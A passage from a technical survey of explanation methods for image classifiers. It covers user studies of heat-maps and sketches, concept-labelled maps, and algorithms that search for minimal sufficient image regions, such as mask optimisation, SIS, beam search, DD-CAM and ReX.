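Even 60.7% is a low score, because the network had detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Most of the participants' mistakes came from expecting the network to be right. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare these cases.

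Maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of those listed with maps and 54.6% without, and the maps accounted for about 30% of the variation. People with maps wrote more about a horse's legs, tail and belly, and less about colour and background. This may be useful if the network relies on the legs, but it could also draw attention away from a general property that matters more.

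*One Explanation is Not Enough* also measured understanding by asking people to predict how the network would respond to parts of a photograph they hadn't yet seen.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In other studies, people judge whether a prediction is correct. This is closer to how someone might use a heat-map at work, but people can often answer by recognising the object themselves. Zhao and colleagues describe two examples. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, users were shown the image, the prediction and a heat-map and asked whether the prediction was correct. In a test called HIVE, users pick out the correct prediction from several explanations without being shown the true class, so that they can't rely on what they already know.

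In the largest study covered here, *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 online participants each judged whether 16 predictions were correct, using LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME maps in three colour scales. They were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 73%. They seem to have accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, so their answers hardly depended on whether the network was right.

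The result shows that people can feel fairly sure of their reading of a heat-map while learning almost nothing from it about whether to accept the prediction. The study had no group without maps, so it can't establish whether the maps helped people, had no effect or made their judgments worse.

The colour scale made no significant difference to accuracy, but it seemed to affect how the task felt to the 78 participants who reported impaired vision, mostly colour blindness. They were less confident than the other participants and found the task harder, and the gap was wider with Cividis, a scale designed for colour-blind readers, than with an ordinary blue-white-red scale. On a measure where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means no overlap, the gap in confidence was 0.46 with Cividis and 0.30 with the ordinary scale.

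This surprising result needs to be replicated before anyone stops using Cividis. The participants reported their own eyesight, and 12% said they were colour-blind, far above the usual rate in the population, so some of the answers may be unreliable.

### Maps that people like

Ratings and preferences are easier to collect than measures of understanding, and they often give more impressive results. Bhusal and colleagues made plain gradient maps for three versions of a network. The first was trained normally. The second was trained adversarially, which teaches a network to give the same answer when someone slightly alters the image to mislead it. The third was trained adversarially and also had an extra step that smooths the feature maps.

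The 65 students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision, and on whether it made them trust the classification. They also saw the three maps side by side and chose the easiest to understand. The researchers took the pictures from two collections of small images, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), and the accuracy figures below are for those collections.

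| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

An improvement of more than one point on a five-point scale is large. But the students trusted the ordinary network's classifications least, although it makes about half as many mistakes on normal images as the other two. Some extra trust in the other two might be justified because they are much harder to fool with altered images, but the students couldn't have known that from the maps. The study also didn't test whether the students could predict what any of the networks would do.

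Some studies test whether people can identify an object from a heat-map, then ask the same people to judge how clear or useful the maps were. For *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants first had to name an object from a heat-map and a masked image. They then saw the full photograph and its label and chose the clearest of several maps. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used photographs containing at least two kinds of object and asked 200 people which one the heat-map was about. It then revealed the answer and asked how well the map had worked.

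Those first questions are more demanding than a rating because they have a correct answer. But they test whether people can recognize an object from the map, and a neat outline of the object would pass that test perfectly, whatever evidence the network had used. Asking people to predict the network's output for a new image is still a better test of whether they understand the network.

### Sketches

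SketchXplain replaces the heat-map's colours with a line drawing. For facial expressions, its network first predicts muscle movements, such as a raised eyebrow or a dropped jaw, and then predicts the expression from them. The method makes a Grad-CAM map for each movement and draws lines where the maps are bright. It then adjusts 24 curved strokes until the drawing is similar to both the photograph and the predicted label, as measured by CLIP, a separate model that compares pictures with text.

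Zhang and colleagues tested how quickly people could read these drawings. They showed faces to 176 online participants for 33 to 167 milliseconds, as photographs, heat-maps, sketches or other kinds of picture. Participants then chose one of six expressions and picked the muscle movements they had noticed.

At 33 milliseconds, people matched the network's label significantly more often with a sketch than with the photograph, and a simple outline of the face also did better than the photograph. With more time, the photograph did best. At all but the shortest exposure, people recalled muscle movements better with SketchXplain than with any other display except the photograph. Heat-maps did worst, and seeing them for longer didn't help people match the label.

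The comparison put heat-maps at a disadvantage because participants saw them without the photograph underneath, and a coloured blob on a blank background can hardly show a smile. Zhang and colleagues had already heard this complaint in an earlier study, in which 19 students described their thinking aloud. In the timed study, participants recalled more of the muscle movements when the map instead masked the less important parts of the photograph, though still fewer than with the sketch.

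The timed test also measured how well the pictures communicated an expression, not how well people understood the network. Zhang and colleagues say that asking people which expression a picture conveyed differs from asking what the network would predict. The method had adjusted the strokes to match the predicted label, so it is not surprising that people could read the label from them. The drawing might still have shown a smile even if the network had recognised happiness by the lighting.

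Zhang and colleagues call the sketches rationalisations that go beyond the original network, and they didn't test whether sketches help people find its errors. Participants in the melanoma study, who saw the sketches laid over the photograph, found them more helpful than heat-maps for judging a lesion's border and shape, though one said they took longer to understand than a simple outline. The study recorded opinions and reasoning from only ten people, so it doesn't show that sketches made anyone's diagnoses more accurate.

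### Names for the highlighted parts

Concept-labelled maps name the feature they highlight. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) start with a list of visible attributes for each class, such as "blue eyes" for a husky, and use a segmentation model to find them in photographs. For each attribute, they average the CNN's internal responses to image parts that show it and subtract the average for parts that show other attributes. The resulting pattern represents the attribute inside the network, and the map marks places where that pattern occurs and LRP also finds evidence for the class.

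Each attribute also gets a weight, which is the share of the class probability that disappears when the method masks it:

weight = (p − p without the attribute) / p

If masking the blue eyes lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. This is more informative than a bright patch over the face, because the viewer can see what the evidence is and roughly how much the prediction depends on it. The weight still depends on the value used to fill the masked area, which is zero here, and it can miss redundant evidence, as masking the ear alone can.

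A bigger limitation is that ConEx can only show evidence that is on its list of attributes. It keeps only attributes that appear often in the class and cover the object well, and the final map adds up only those. The copyright tag on the horse photographs would probably not have been on a list of what horses look like, so a concept-labelled map might have shown a mane and legs while the classifier relied on the tag. Leaving out a spurious cue that the network does use makes the explanation worse, though Elisha and colleagues suggest that grounding explanations in concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations.

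### When a strange map is the accurate one

If a network relies on evidence that people would find strange, a faithful map of it should look strange too. Alqaraawi and colleagues argue that people divide an image into meaningful parts, whereas CNNs respond to patterns that needn't match any part a person would name. They want explanations to make this difference clear to users. Their study suggests that this is hard, since people who saw the maps wrote about legs and tails. A bright line along a horse's leg doesn't prove that the network has anything like the concept of a leg.

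In one example of such meaningless evidence, Cohen and colleagues built a "smiling" classifier that also responded to arched eyebrows, then used a standard method to find small pixel changes that would lower its output. The changes added many small swirls to the face but didn't straighten the mouth or flatten the eyebrows. The swirls changed the "smiling" prediction but not the "arched eyebrows" prediction. An accurate map of what had changed the output would have highlighted the swirls, and most viewers would have found it useless.

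This example is weaker than it looks because it only shows sensitivity. The swirls could change the output, but the classifier may have relied on the mouth and eyebrows in the original photograph rather than on similar patterns.

Cohen and colleagues' own method avoids the swirls by allowing only changes that their image generator can draw. This keeps the faces realistic, and it made the change to the eyebrows visible. They acknowledge that the method can't reveal a cue that the generator can't draw. SketchXplain and ConEx are limited in a similar way by their strokes and their list of attributes. All three are easier to understand partly because they leave out whatever doesn't fit a form that people recognise.

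Clearer maps aren't always less faithful, however. In Bhusal and colleagues' study, the tidier maps did about as well as the noisy ones on the ROAD test, where higher scores are better. On Fashion-MNIST, maps from the ordinary network scored 0.22 and those from the smoothed network scored 0.23. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.20 and 0.24. The researchers got the clearer maps by training a different network, not by cleaning up the maps afterwards. This approach makes the network less accurate, and it doesn't help someone who needs an explanation of a network already in use.

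For such a user, the safest improvements are probably to put the map over the photograph, name the class and the alternative, and print the colour scale and threshold. These changes would remove several causes of confusion without hiding any evidence. Removing the speckle or turning it into a familiar shape is riskier, because the speckle may be part of what the network used.

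## Searching for a region that is enough for the prediction

If a photograph is divided into four patches, a network might predict "bird" whenever patch 3 is visible, or patches 1 and 2 are both visible. Patch 4 makes no difference. Masking any single patch leaves the prediction unchanged, because patches 1 and 2 remain visible if patch 3 is masked, and patch 3 remains visible otherwise. An occlusion map made by hiding one patch at a time is therefore blank, even though the prediction depends on patches 1, 2 and 3.

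A search for sufficient regions does find the evidence. A region is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else is masked, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. Here {3} and {1, 2} are both minimal sufficient regions. The region {1, 3} is sufficient but not minimal, because patch 3 is enough alone. The region {1, 2} is minimal even though {3} is smaller, because neither patch 1 nor patch 2 is enough alone.

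With four patches, a computer can try all 16 combinations. A 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion, so practical methods try only a tiny fraction of them. Some also require only a weaker property, 1-minimality, which means that removing any single piece loses the prediction. The two properties are the same if showing more of the image never loses the prediction, but the ladybug photograph showed that it sometimes does. If a network predicted "bird" from patches 1, 2 and 3 together and from patch 1 alone, but not from any pair, the region {1, 2, 3} would be 1-minimal and still contain two unnecessary patches.

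### Optimised masks

In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi turned the search into an optimisation problem. Every pixel gets a mask value between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (untouched). The computer then follows the gradient to adjust these values, step by step, so as to maximise

class score of the masked photograph − λ × (area of the mask) − β × (roughness of the mask)

The constants λ and β set the penalty for a large or ragged mask, and they have no obvious right values. Suppose one mask keeps 20% of the photograph and gets a score of 10, while another keeps 5% and gets 8. If the penalty is 0.1 per percentage point, the larger mask has the higher final score, 8 against 7.5. If it is 0.2, the smaller mask does, 7 against 6.

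In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi made this objection to the earlier method and removed the trade-off. Their method fixes the area in advance and looks for the smooth mask of that area with the highest class score. To enforce the area, it sorts the mask values and penalises any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. It repeats the search for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then picks the smallest area whose score matches that of the full photograph. At 1,600 steps per area, this takes nearly 10,000 forward and backward passes per photograph.

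The result is easier to interpret, because a 10% mask always keeps 10% of the image. In a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. Fong and colleagues also say that no smaller mask could reach the same score, but that is true only if the optimiser found the best mask at every smaller area. Gradient steps can get stuck, and the areas tested are far apart, so a 20% mask might contain a 12% region that is sufficient on its own. The method also gives only one region per photograph, so in the four-patch example it would return {3} and the user would not learn about {1, 2}.

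They report that for 98.45% of ImageNet validation photographs, the score rose steadily as the area grew, up to the size they chose. The optimiser selected which pixels to add, so this doesn't show that extra pixels are generally harmless.

Trędowicz and colleagues went back to a price on area in their 2026 method, SEAMS, but let the computer learn the area along with the mask. They minimise

average of (output for the masked photograph − output for the original)² + 2α

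where α is the budget, roughly the share of the photograph that may stay visible. Each pixel has an adjustable strength, and its mask value is α times that strength divided by the average strength, cut off at 1. With a budget of 0.25, a pixel four times as strong as average is fully visible, and an average one is only a quarter visible. Pixels therefore compete for the budget, and most end up close to 0 or 1. The output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations. If it is a probability, the squared difference also penalises a region that makes the network *more* confident than the full photograph did.

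The fill for the hidden pixels is a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and a badly distorted one. The distorted copy is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive the blur. But its share of the mixture is α, which ended up between 1% and 2% for class probabilities in a test on ten photographs, so nearly all of the final fill is blur. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent CNN, a budget of about 1.2% kept the average probability at 0.846 with a blurred background. That region is very small, but the blur still gave the network the rough layout of the scene. Trędowicz and colleagues say that their regions are sufficient only together with the fill.

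To compare SEAMS with other methods, the researchers kept the top 10% of pixels on each map and filled in the rest from neighbouring values. On a vision transformer, the average probability of the class was 74.2% with SEAMS, 42.8% with an earlier mask optimiser called iGOS++, and 23.7% with the fixed-area method. There is less evidence for CNNs. On retinal photographs of premature babies, SEAMS scored 65.9 on a deletion test and SmoothGrad scored 62.8, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

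In that comparison, SEAMS ran for 500 steps, which took about 49 seconds per image. A 50-step run took five seconds and, on a subset of 100 images, did better on the 10% test (79.6% against 73.1%). Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer run leaves fewer pixels in the mask, so it ranks fewer of them. The test therefore penalises SEAMS for finding a smaller region, which is its aim.

SEAMS also picks one region when any of several would be enough. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, it tends to keep one or a few berries and hide the others. Its choice is fairly stable for a given network. The regions from two runs on ConvNeXt-Tiny with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.60, measured as shared area divided by total area. The overlap between the regions for ConvNeXt-Tiny and those for a small vision transformer was only 0.13.

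### Removing pixels one at a time

The sufficient input subsets method (SIS) starts from the whole image and masks it one pixel at a time. At each step, it tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked. The explanation consists of just enough of the last-masked pixels to reach a confidence threshold set by the user, such as 99%.

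In the four-patch example, the first step is a tie, because no single patch matters. If the computer breaks ties by removing the lowest-numbered patch, it removes patches 1, 2 and 4 and ends with {3}. If it removes the highest-numbered patch instead, it removes 4 and 3 and ends with {1, 2}. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found a similar effect on real images. The selected pixels for one of their CNNs clustered along the bottom edge of the pictures, which they traced to the way their program broke ties.

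The number of network runs grows with the square of the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels and needs about 525,000 runs for a full ranking. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph would need about 1.26 billion. Carter and colleagues therefore introduced Batched Gradient SIS, which uses a single gradient to rank all the remaining pixels and masks many of them at once. Masking 100 at a time would cut the work for the photograph to about 500 gradient computations. The final region is still sufficient, since the method checks it by running the network, but it may be larger than the one the slow search would find.

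The regions are very small, averaging less than 5% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 at 99% confidence and about 9% on ImageNet at 90% confidence. The method doesn't require the pixels to touch, and most of the regions are scattered dots that look meaningless. In a photograph of a pizza, the selected pixels lay mainly along the plate and on the table.

To test whether such dots merely exploit how the network reacts to strange pictures, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on images that contained only the selected 5% of pixels. One network reached 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as with full images, while training on a random 5% gave 50.3%. They conclude that the dots carry real patterns in the dataset. That may well be right, but the experiment has the weakness that Rong and colleagues found in ROAR. The search had picked the pixels in each test picture to support the original network's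 prediction, so their *positions* could reveal that prediction to the new network.

### Building up from a few patches

Working on patches makes the search much smaller. *One Explanation is Not Enough* divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and counts a region as sufficient if it keeps at least 90% of the original probability for the class. The first of its two search methods tries the combinations, about a thousand in all, of the ten patches that rank highest on an existing heat-map.

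The other method, beam search, builds several regions in parallel. It works as follows:

1. Start with the *w* highest-ranked patches on the heat-map, each as a region of its own.
2. For each region, make 15 larger candidates by adding one of the 15 highest-ranked patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the network on all the candidates and keep the *w* with the highest probability for the class.
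4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the regions are sufficient and no smaller part of them is.

With *w* = 15, each round takes 225 runs, so reaching a region of ten patches takes about 2,000 runs. The search outputs a set of regions, which suits a network that can reach its answer in more than one way. The four-patch network's rule is "patch 3, or both patches 1 and 2", and each minimal region is one of these alternatives.

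For 80% of the ImageNet validation photographs, beam search found a region of at most ten patches (about a fifth of the image) that was sufficient for a VGG network's prediction. Taking the top patches from Grad-CAM, or from a mask optimiser called I-GOS, produced such a region for only about half. This is a fair reason to search combinations of patches rather than rely on a ranking, since a ranking can put two redundant patches at the top and leave out a third that the prediction also depends on.

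The search still depends on the heat-map, because a patch near the bottom of the ranking may never enter a candidate. A narrow beam can also return a region that is larger than necessary. Suppose the beam width *w* is 1 and the heat-map ranks patch 1 of the bird first. If the network is slightly more confident with patches 1 and 3 than with patches 1 and 2, the search moves to {1, 3}. That region is sufficient but not minimal, since patch 3 alone is enough, and the search can't remove patch 1 because it only adds patches. A wider beam would probably also have started from patch 3.

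### Greedy selection and diminishing returns

A greedy search is simpler still. It keeps one region and, at each step, adds the piece that helps most. There is usually no guarantee of a good result, but there is one if the measure of "help" is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns.

Suppose we score a selection by how many different parts of a bird it shows. One piece shows the beak and the eye, and another shows the eye and the wing. The piece with the wing adds 2 to an empty selection, but only 1 if the beak piece is already there. In general, a score F is submodular if, for any selection A inside a larger selection B and any piece r outside B,

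F(A with r) − F(A) ≥ F(B with r) − F(B)

If F also starts at zero and never falls when a piece is added, the greedy choice of *k* pieces reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with *k* pieces.

A network's own confidence isn't submodular in general. In the four-patch example, patch 2 adds nothing to an empty selection, but added to patch 1 it produces "bird". The return grows instead of shrinking. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, therefore designed a separate score with four parts:

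- how certain a specially trained network is about the visible pieces
- how different the pieces are from one another
- how closely the network's internal features for the visible pieces match the target
- how poorly the features for the *rest* of the image match it

The last two parts of the score reward a region that is enough for the prediction and that leaves little evidence for it in the rest of the photograph. The method divides the photograph into patches, ranks them with an existing heat-map, groups patches of similar rank into pieces, and then selects pieces greedily. With 25 pieces, a complete ranking takes 325 evaluations of the score.

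Chen and colleagues state that their score is submodular and never falls as pieces are added, and that the 63% guarantee therefore applies. Their proof is weak because it assumes that each piece is so small that adding it hardly changes three of the score's four parts, and that every added piece "contributes" to the explanation. Without the second assumption, the part that measures difference can fall. This part adds up each piece's distance to its nearest neighbour, so two pieces at a distance of 1 score 1 + 1 = 2. Adding an exact copy of one of them lowers the total to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

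Even a valid guarantee would apply only to the four-part score. The user chooses how many pieces to select, and the network may not make the same prediction from those pieces alone. Adding pieces in ranked order until the prediction returns would give a sufficient region, but not necessarily a minimal one.

As a ranking, the method does well on masking tests, though these suit it because, like RISE, it works by masking. It improved the deletion and insertion scores of all six heat-map methods that Chen and colleagues started from, on two face collections and one of birds. For Grad-CAM on one of the face collections, the deletion area fell from 0.287 to 0.155, and the insertion area rose from 0.372 to 0.493. The result also depends on the starting heat-map. On the bird photographs, the insertion area was 0.726 with the best map, but 0.616 when the search used a plain 10 by 10 grid.

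Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, removed this dependence in a successor called LiMA. It divides the photograph into superpixels, usually 49, and needs no heat-map. It also ranks the pieces from both ends. Each round adds the most helpful piece to the front of the list, then compares a few of the least helpful ones and moves the worst to the back. A plain greedy ranking of 49 pieces takes 1,225 evaluations. LiMA needs about 625 if it considers one candidate for the back each time, and more if it considers several. The measured speed-up was 1.6 times. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, because a useful piece may end up at the back by mistake.

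LiMA's results for a ResNet-101 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs are mixed. The last column gives the correlation between the importance of masked pieces and the resulting drop in the network's output.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.052 | 0.148 | 0.182 |
| RISE | 0.110 | 0.492 | 0.383 |
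| HSIC-Attribution | 0.087 | 0.445 | 0.581 |
| LiMA | 0.057 | 0.654 | 0.420 |

LiMA performs far better than the other methods on insertion, the test closest to sufficiency. Integrated gradients is slightly better than LiMA on deletion, and HSIC-Attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the output, is clearly better on the correlation.

The LiMA study also contains evidence against the assumption that the pieces are small. Chen and colleagues counted how often adding one piece changed the network's response by more than 0.5, and found such jumps in all the models they examined, especially the larger ones. When a model's prediction was wrong, adding a piece was also more likely to lower the response by that much. A piece that moves the output by half its range isn't small in the sense that the 2024 proof requires. Beam search has trouble with such images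 too, and Chen and colleagues call a search guided by confidence alone unstable.

### DD-CAM: searching inside the network

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, search over feature maps instead of image patches. They look for a small set of feature maps in the last convolutional layer that preserves the prediction when the others are set to zero, and draw a heat-map from that set. This avoids having to fill in removed parts of the image. Each test also takes little compute, since only the layers after the feature maps have to run again.

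The search comes from delta debugging, a technique for finding the part of a program's input that makes it crash. It works like this:

1. Split the feature maps into two groups.
2. Set one group to zero and run the rest of the network. If the top class stays the same, discard that group for good and go back to step 1 with the remaining maps.
3. If no group can go, split the maps into twice as many groups and try again.
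4. Stop when every group is a single map and none can go.

Khadka and colleagues give an example with eight interacting maps, of which the network needs only maps 2 and 4.

| Maps left | Set to zero, in order | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 8 | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} | {5, 6, 7, 8} goes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1} | 1 goes |
| 2, 3, 4 | {2, 3}, {4}, {2}, {3} | 3 goes |
| 2, 4 | {2}, {4} | neither can go |

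That is 11 tests for eight maps, so the method saves no tests here. It does when a network has hundreds of maps and needs only a few of them, because large groups can then be removed early. For M maps, the number of tests grows as M log M in good cases and as M² in the worst. The result is 1-minimal but may not be the smallest possible set, and testing in a different order may give a different set.

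### Why one pass isn't always enough

In CNNs like ResNet-50, which average each feature map before a single final layer, each map contributes to every class score independently of the other maps. For these networks, Khadka and colleagues take a shortcut: they test each map only once and discard it if the prediction stays the same without it. They say this gives the same guarantee of 1-minimality, but there is a counterexample with only three maps.

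Let the maps add +1, +2 and −2.5 to the winning margin, which is the winner's score minus the runner-up's. The total is 0.5, so the network predicts the winner. The pass tests the maps in that order:

| Map tested | Margin without it | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | keep |
| +2 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | keep |
| −2.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | discard |

The pass ends with the maps +1 and +2, though either alone would give a positive margin. Both were necessary only while the third map was lowering the margin, but the pass discards that map last and doesn't recheck the other two.

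The right condition for a single pass is therefore that no map ever counts against the prediction, rather than that the maps are independent. A map that is needed among many is then also needed among fewer. Trained networks don't meet this condition in general, since their final layers contain negative weights and many maps support a rival class. Repeating the pass until it removes no more maps fixes the problem. In the example, a second pass would discard the +1 map and leave the +2 map. Khadka and colleagues don't measure how often their single pass leaves unneeded maps behind, so "minimal" is best read as "reduced" for networks of this type.

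### From surviving maps to a picture

DD-CAM weights each surviving map by how far the class score falls without it:

weight of map i = dropᵢ / (sum of all the drops)

It then adds up the weighted maps, rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

The drop for map i is the original score minus the score with only the other surviving maps. If the discarded maps stay at zero during this step, as the description suggests, the weights also reflect the effect of removing them. Suppose two surviving maps add 4 and 1 to the class score, and the discarded maps had added 5, for an original score of 10. Without the first surviving map the score is 1, and without the second it is 4. The drops are 9 and 6, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. If the discarded maps had instead lowered the score by 2, the original score would be 3 and the drops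 would be 2 and −1. The second surviving map would then get a negative weight even though it raises the class score.

More importantly, the sufficient set consists of whole feature maps, each covering the entire image, so the picture doesn't show a sufficient region of the photograph. Masking everything outside the bright area and running the network again might change the prediction. The picture also has the same coarse grid as any feature-activation map.

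Khadka and colleagues describe DD-CAM as the first method to apply minimal sufficiency inside a network. Fong and colleagues had already searched for small sufficient sets of feature maps in 2019, though using delta debugging for this may well be new. For a photograph of a Leonberger dog, 25 of the 528 feature maps in a GoogLeNet layer were enough to match the full score. Fong and colleagues searched by optimising a mask, which did not guarantee 1-minimality.

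### Results on photographs and X-rays

Khadka and colleagues compared DD-CAM with seven other feature-activation methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. These are the averages for three CNNs with a single final layer and for three VGG networks, whose several final layers require the full search:

| | DD-CAM, single layer | Grad-CAM, single layer | DD-CAM, VGG | Grad-CAM, VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
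| Loss of confidence when only the highlighted parts stay visible (lower is better) | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.191 |
| Share of images where confidence rises instead (higher is better) | 0.467 | 0.420 | 0.312 | 0.279 |
| Loss of confidence when the highlighted parts are masked (higher is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.542 | 0.512 |
| Seconds per image | 1.54 | 0.02 | 1.83 | 0.01 |

DD-CAM was best in 15 of 18 comparisons across these two groups and a pair of vision transformers. Most of its leads on the CNNs were small. On the VGG networks, Score-CAM came within 0.007 of it on the first measure, and Ablation-CAM came within 0.003 on the third. Someone who already uses Grad-CAM on a ResNet would gain little by switching to DD-CAM, which takes about 60 times as much computing time.

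The gap was much larger on 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the disease. The network was a DenseNet-121.

| | Overlap with the box | Share of the highlight inside the box | Share of the box highlighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DD-CAM | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.692 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.181 | 0.251 | 0.568 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.204 |

DD-CAM's overlap was 45% higher than that of Recipro-CAM, the best of the other methods, which finds the importance of each grid position without gradients. These figures are localisation scores, so they aren't evidence of faithfulness. Khadka and colleagues also call the DD-CAM highlights compact, because each formed a single patch. But on average about 70% of the highlighted area lay outside the box, and the figures imply that a typical highlight was more than twice as large as the box.

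## Regions defined by causation or backed by a proof

If a search hides the rest of a photograph with grey, its result might not hold when the rest is blacked out or blurred instead. Some researchers have tried to make stronger claims by using definitions from the theory of causation. Others have tried to prove that the prediction stays the same however the remaining pixels change within a stated range.

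### Pixels as switches

Kelly and Chockler build on a simple causal model of an image classifier. Every pixel has a switch, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fill replaces it. The outcome is 1 if the network still gives the image its original class, and 0 otherwise. The switches are independent, so setting one does not affect the others, and running the network gives the outcome for any combination.

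In everyday speech, something causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This definition fails for the network that predicts "bird" from patch 3, or from patches 1 and 2 together, because masking any single patch changes nothing. The theory deals with such backups by letting us mask other patches first. A patch's responsibility is

responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other patches we have to mask, with the prediction still intact, before masking this one changes the prediction. A patch that changes the prediction by itself has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1. For patch 3 of the bird, we have to mask patch 1 or 2 first, so its responsibility is 1/2. For patches 1 and 2 we have to mask patch 3 first, so theirs is also 1/2. Patch 4 never matters and gets 0.

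This is better than the occlusion map, which was blank. But patches 1, 2 and 3 get the same value, even though only patch 3 is enough on its own.

### How ReX grows a region

Exact responsibilities would take far too many runs of the network, so a tool called ReX estimates them. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, describe the steps:

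1. Divide the image at random into four superpixels. (Unlike LIME's, these don't follow the outlines in the picture.)
2. Mask every combination of them, usually with zeros, and run the network on the results.
3. Share out responsibility according to which combinations keep the class.
4. Split the superpixels in those combinations into smaller ones and test them in the same way.
5. Repeat the whole procedure many times from new random divisions.
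6. Rank the pixels by responsibility, and add them to a blank image in that order until the original class returns.

The number of runs is at most roughly 2⁴ × the number of pixels × the number of repetitions, or about 16 million for a 224-by-224 photograph and 20 repetitions. ReX takes only seconds, so it must normally need far fewer runs.

The last step only adds pixels, so, like a narrow beam search, it can leave unnecessary ones in the region. Kelly and Chockler call their regions approximations for reasons like this. They prove that deciding whether a region exactly meets their definitions is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

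### Sufficient, necessary and complete regions

Their 2025 definitions cover three kinds of region, and in each case no smaller part of the region may meet the same requirement.

| Kind | Requirement | For the bird |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | The class stays when everything else is masked | {3} and {1, 2} |
| Necessary | The class changes when the region is masked | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |
| Complete | Both | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

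Necessary and complete regions can differ. If a network required patches 1 and 2 together, each patch would be necessary, but only the pair would be complete.

If revealing more of an image never changes the predicted class, every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one. If two such regions didn't overlap, we could show the sufficient one while masking the necessary one, and the network would have to both predict the class and not predict it. Revealing more of the ladybug photograph does change the predicted class, so for real networks sufficient and necessary regions can be entirely separate.

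To find a complete region, the algorithm adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility and masks the same pixels in the photograph. It stops when the network assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. With its complete region masked, the ladybug is classified as a "leaf beetle", and a colobus monkey as a guenon, another monkey. The monkey's region is mainly the muzzle, so the network apparently uses the muzzle to tell the species apart and other evidence to identify the animal as a monkey.

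Kelly and Chockler tested two CNNs and a vision transformer on three photo collections, always replacing masked pixels with zero. ReX's sufficient regions averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image. When they ranked the pixels by LIME's map instead, the regions averaged about 14%. The whole calculation took about 6 seconds per image for the CNNs and 16 for the transformer.

These small regions can be sufficient to preserve the network's top class while losing most of its confidence. For one photograph of a washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.6 on the whole image and 0.04 on the sufficient region, where "washbasin" was still narrowly the top class out of 1,000. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user set a share of the original confidence that the region must retain. They also define a "1-complete" region, which must reproduce the original confidence almost exactly.

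Such regions averaged 53% of the image with ReX's ranking, 54% with LIME's and 59% with Grad-CAM's. The algorithm sometimes adds pixels only to lower the confidence to its original level, so these averages don't show that the networks need half of every photograph. The washbasin's complete region gave a confidence of 0.757, higher than the original, and the algorithm had to add pixels until 82% of the image was visible to bring the confidence back down to 0.6.

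### Turning a healthy scan into a diseased one

A sufficient region is less useful when a network finds no tumour, since the explanation should then be about something missing. Kelly and colleagues therefore ask what change would make the network classify a healthy scan as diseased. For a scan classified as healthy, their method finds the most similar scan classified as diseased and looks up its ReX region. It then places a small rectangle at the same location in the healthy scan and gradually shifts the brightness of the pixels inside towards the values in that region. If the classification doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.

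They tested this on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which CNNs had classified as negative. They report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from image generators. The network had missed a real tumour in one slice, and a small alteration to that slice changed its classification to "tumour".

Kelly and colleagues' claim that every change is traceable to evidence the classifier itself used is only partly true, because the method sorts the region's brightness values and discards their arrangement. A network that recognised a tumour by its texture or shape might therefore respond to the new patch for a different reason. The test is still useful for its intended purpose of finding out how little it takes to change a diagnosis.

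### Trading sufficiency against necessity

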